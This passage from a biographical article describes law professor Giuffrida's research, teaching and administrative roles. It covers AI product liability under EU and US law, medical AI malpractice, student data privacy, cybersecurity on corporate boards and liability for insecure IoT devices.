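The European Union has legislated on both problems. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It defines software as a product, including AI systems and software used through the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. Victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

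The directive also makes a defect and its effects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant shows is likely, though the company can try to rebut that presumption.

This would help the homeowners, but perhaps not enough. With six possible causes, they might struggle to show that a defect in any one product was even likely. An intruder's involvement would weaken their claim less than in Giuffrida's analysis, because cybersecurity counts in deciding whether a product is defective, and a maker remains fully liable to the victim even if someone else contributed to the harm. The owner of the smoke detector would probably gain less, because the directive covers injury, damage to property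 and the destruction or corruption of private data, but not purely financial loss, such as money stolen with her banking details.

### Medical AI since 2020

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that medical advice from ChatGPT caused him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, Law360 reported in *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Giuffrida and Treece wrote about AI that reaches patients through a physician or a hospital and left products liability aside, so their analysis largely doesn't cover a claim against the company behind a chatbot.

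Their prediction that the standard of care would rise still looks plausible for physicians. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke advised physicians to use AI for now to confirm rather than replace their judgment. But she also cited research in which potential jurors thought it reasonable to follow a correct AI recommendation. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported that its system got 83% of very hard simulated cases right, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. Simulations leave out much of what happens in a clinic, but with a gap that large, physicians may find it hard to justify ignoring such a tool once hospitals have it.

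The prediction that using AI adds little liability depends on physicians being able to tell good advice from bad. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, points to growing evidence that they are poorly prepared to do this. If courts require physicians to use AI and also expect them to catch its mistakes, physicians could have to pay for errors that the developer or the hospital was better placed to prevent.

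## Teaching, university posts and later research

Giuffrida began teaching a course on the law of AI in spring 2018, the year of her first article on the subject. Lederer and Vermeys, her co-authors on that article, also taught the course. William & Mary Law School's *Center for Legal & Court Technology* gives the course's full title as "AI & More: Legal Issues Likely to Arise from AI & Related Emerging Technologies". They had taught it four times by mid-2021, according to *The Center for Legal & Court Technology*.

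Easterbrook aimed his complaint about "the law of the horse" at courses like this one. Lessig replied in 1999 that a course on the internet can also teach something general, because it shows how software, like law, limits what people can do. One could defend "AI & More" in a similar way, because a class on connected devices repeatedly deals with accidents that have no traceable cause, a topic that a torts class may cover in an hour.

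Easterbrook still has a point that such a course goes out of date quickly. Students who took it in 2018 graduated before ChatGPT came out. Their knowledge of particular products is probably of little use now, but what they learned about negligence and proof still applies.

Giuffrida currently teaches AI Law & Policy. William & Mary Law School lists the course in her December 2025 profile but doesn't say whether it is the old course under a new name.

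She also helped to develop the Reveley Interdisciplinary Cyber and Information Security Essentials Seminar, which finished its second year in 2021. She teaches it with professors from the university's Mason School of Business and its computer science department. Responding to a data breach, for example, draws on law, business and computer science. A computer scientist can explain how the attacker got in, a business professor can estimate what the company will lose, and a lawyer can determine which customers and regulators the company must tell, and how soon.

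In May 2021 the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative announced $1 million for seven projects in which Virginia students would learn cybersecurity by doing it. Giuffrida and three business school colleagues won funding for one in which their students would advise small and medium businesses in southeastern Virginia. Giuffrida hoped the work would help create "a diverse and talented pipeline of competent professionals". Many small businesses can't afford a security specialist, and their weaknesses can hurt larger companies. In 2013, for example, hackers got into Target's network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor.

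She also teaches international business transactions, international commercial arbitration and mediation. She has taught business law to undergraduate and graduate students at the business school.

### From the center to the provost's office

While teaching these courses, Giuffrida also served as Interim Director of the law school's LL.M. program, which had first brought her to Williamsburg in 2001. The dates of her directorship are not public.

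On July 1, 2023, she became Assistant Dean for Academic & Faculty Affairs, a new position. She was responsible for adjunct faculty matters and the academic side of the school's online and executive programs. The adjuncts are practicing lawyers and public officials who teach part-time, and she had herself moved from practice to teaching. William & Mary Law School reported that its dean, A. Benjamin Spencer, expected her to be valuable in supporting the adjuncts.

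Giuffrida is now Associate Provost for Faculty Affairs & Development, a post that covers the whole university. The provost is William & Mary's chief academic and budget officer. The associate provost's job was new when Pamela Eddy, a professor of education, started in it in January 2023. According to William & Mary's announcement, Eddy's duties included faculty grievances. The university advertised the post again on February 17, 2025, to its own employees only. Giuffrida held it by December 2025, but the date of her appointment is not public.

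William & Mary's advertisement, *Associate Provost for Faculty Affairs & Development*, describes a job that covers professors' careers from recruitment to retirement. The holder runs training and awards, monitors workloads, mediates faculty issues, and interprets and updates the Faculty Handbook. Much of this work is familiar to lawyers, especially those who have taken part in mediations, though the university did not ask for a lawyer. It preferred candidates with experience of confidential conversations on sensitive topics. The post is a twelve-month assignment, which probably leaves Giuffrida less time for research than before.

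She has stepped down as Deputy Director of CLCT but still teaches. She also directs the Law and Emerging Technologies concentration in the law school's Master of Legal Studies, a degree for people who need to know some law but don't plan to practice it. The law school gave her its John Marshall Award in 2024 for character, leadership and service. Each graduating class from 2021 to 2025 named her the faculty member who had most influenced its education.

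### Smart cities and student data

Giuffrida's publications from 2021 to 2023 focus more on privacy and oversight than on liability for accidents. *Smart Cities and Sustainability*, a 2021 symposium article in William & Mary's environmental law review, has a subtitle about whether such cities pose "a new challenge to accountability". A smart city uses sensors and shared data to run services such as traffic lights, street lighting and water, so it is a large example of what she had called an AI Ecosystem.

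A dispute in Naperville, Illinois, shows how sustainability and accountability can conflict. As part of a program to modernize the grid, the city's electric utility installed meters that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes. Readings that frequent can reveal when people are home and what they are doing. A group of residents sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that collecting the data was a search under the Constitution, but a reasonable one. It is much harder for residents to refuse a meter from the only utility in town than to avoid buying a smart speaker they distrust.

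American cities are also often immune from injury lawsuits over policy decisions, such as how to design a road. If a city had owned the dam in Giuffrida's 2019 article, the homeowners might have had to overcome that immunity before a court considered why the floodgates opened.

In 2023, Giuffrida and Alex Hall published a comparison of student privacy in the UK and the US in the *British Journal of Educational Technology*. According to its title, it looks "beyond learning environments", which could include university records of when students enter a dormitory, connect to the Wi-Fi or buy lunch.

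American and British law protect such data differently, and British students have more ways to object. The main American law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, covers education records at institutions that receive federal education money, so a student who objects to Wi-Fi tracking may have to show that the logs count as education records. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that students can't sue under the act, so they can only complain to the Department of Education. British data protection law covers personal data in general, whatever the university collected it for. It lets students complain to a regulator or claim compensation in court, although few are likely to sue over Wi-Fi logs.

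### Advice for companies

In December 2023, *MIT Sloan Management Review* published *Adding cybersecurity expertise to your board*, which Giuffrida wrote with three co-authors (Abraham, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023). The article offers boards a way to choose a director who understands cyber risk. It cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 64% of directors said their board was spending more time on cybersecurity, but only 19% said it had added a member with experience in the field during the past year.

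Abraham and colleagues assess candidates on technical expertise, business sense, clear communication, a network of contacts, and awareness of new technology. They list three or four qualifications under each heading, and for each one a candidate gets two points for being highly qualified, one for being qualified, and none for lacking it. One security chief said communication matters because directors don't know what 200 unpatched vulnerabilities mean, but they understand a possible liability of $400 million.

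The scoring is simple enough for a board to use, but the article sets no minimum for any heading. Business sense accounts for only six of the 36 points across the 18 qualifications, so a technician with no business experience could still score 30. A board would do better to require a reasonable score under each heading than to rank candidates by their totals.

The evidence also comes largely from people with an interest in boards appointing cybersecurity experts. The article draws on consulting work, conference discussions and interviews with 15 chief information security officers who sit on boards, according to O'Reilly's *Adding Cybersecurity Expertise to Your Board*. These officers can describe the job well, but they are unlikely to say that boards could manage without them. The article doesn't compare companies with and without such directors, so it can't show that appointing one prevents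 attacks.

The article also wrongly states that new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require American public companies to disclose their directors' level of cybersecurity expertise. The SEC proposed this in March 2022 but dropped it from the final rules of July 2023. Under those rules, companies must describe how their boards oversee cyber risk and disclose their managers' expertise rather than their directors'. The article's source for the claim is a Deloitte publication from June 2022, before the rules were final. A board may still want an expert, but it has less legal pressure to find one than the article suggests.

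The article recommends that directors share warnings about attacks, even with competitors, but consult the company's lawyers first because of antitrust rules. Giuffrida had earlier practiced competition law, and her 2009 note on chemicals regulation dealt with a similar problem.

In 2024 she discussed AI on a podcast from the Innovation Research Interchange, an association for people who manage innovation at companies. She and the host, Lee Green, covered recent court cases, the EU's AI Act and how businesses could reduce their risks. The AI Act imposes heavier duties on riskier uses of AI, and it can apply to a system developed in the United States if people in the EU use its output. Giuffrida had also explained new EU rules to businesses fifteen years earlier, at Dechert.

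### Insecure devices again

In 2025, Giuffrida returned to the problem of the hacker who got into a home network through the owner's smoke detector. *"We Can't Allow IoT Vendors to Pass Off All Such Liability to the Consumer"* is about American legal perspectives on liability for the security of IoT products. She wrote it with Prianka Mandal, Amit Seal Ami, Daniel Shin, Ella Sullivan and Adwait Nadkarni. Shin had been a research fellow at CLCT. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, in San Francisco that May.

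It was also a project of William & Mary's Secure Platforms Lab, a computer science group that looks for weaknesses in smartphones and connected devices. The lab had already studied security certification for IoT products and what people in the industry thought of it. Certification usually tests a product against a standard at one point in time. Liability can give the maker a reason to keep fixing the product after selling it, but only if customers have a realistic chance of winning a lawsuit.

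The detector's owner might not be able to recover her loss from the company. In 2019, Giuffrida focused on whether the company should have foreseen the hack. But even if the owner proves that it should have, most American states limit tort claims for purely financial loss, and the hacker took her banking data without hurting her or damaging her house. The EU's new directive has much the same gap. If the hacker had switched off the alarm and she had been hurt in a fire, her products liability claim would have been much stronger.

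Her contract may not help either. American sales law generally lets a seller disclaim implied promises about quality and limit what it will pay if something goes wrong, although some states restrict this for consumer goods. If a company puts such terms in the detector's app, she could recover little more than the price of a cheap smoke detector.

Owners who sue before anyone has attacked them face a different obstacle, which is proving a loss. In 2015, researchers took control of a Jeep remotely, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners whose cars had not been hacked sued, saying they had overpaid for vehicles with a security flaw. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022 because the owners had not supported that claim with evidence when the company challenged it.

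Sometimes the victim is someone other than the customer. In 2016, attackers used a huge number of hijacked cameras, routers and video recorders to overload Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, making Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many users. The devices' owners may never have noticed. A contract with the owners can't take away Dyn's right to sue, but Dyn would have had to show which manufacturers' carelessness caused the outage, and it had bought nothing from any of them.

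By 2021, April Sawhill, a senior researcher at CLCT, had looked at public nuisance suits against technology companies as another possibility. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, and a state could sue on behalf of everyone who had lost service. But courts have been wary of applying public nuisance law to manufacturers. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected such a claim against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson and overturned a $465 million judgment.

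### After Executive Order 14110

Giuffrida has also co-written a chapter, *AI Governance Beyond EO 14110*, for a Cambridge University Press book on AI in civil disputes. The law school still listed it as forthcoming in December 2025. Its subtitle mentions federal efforts, state regulations and civil litigation.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and ordered a new plan that would put more weight on deregulation and national competitiveness. Under that plan, released in July, federal agencies were to consider withholding money from states with burdensome AI rules.

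Biden's order expressly created no right to sue, so revoking it took no claim away from injured people. The families below Giuffrida's dam would have relied mainly on state tort law anyway. State AI laws don't necessarily help injured people either. Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems, for example, left enforcement to the state's attorney general, so a resident who lost a job or a loan because of a biased system would have needed some other law to sue under.
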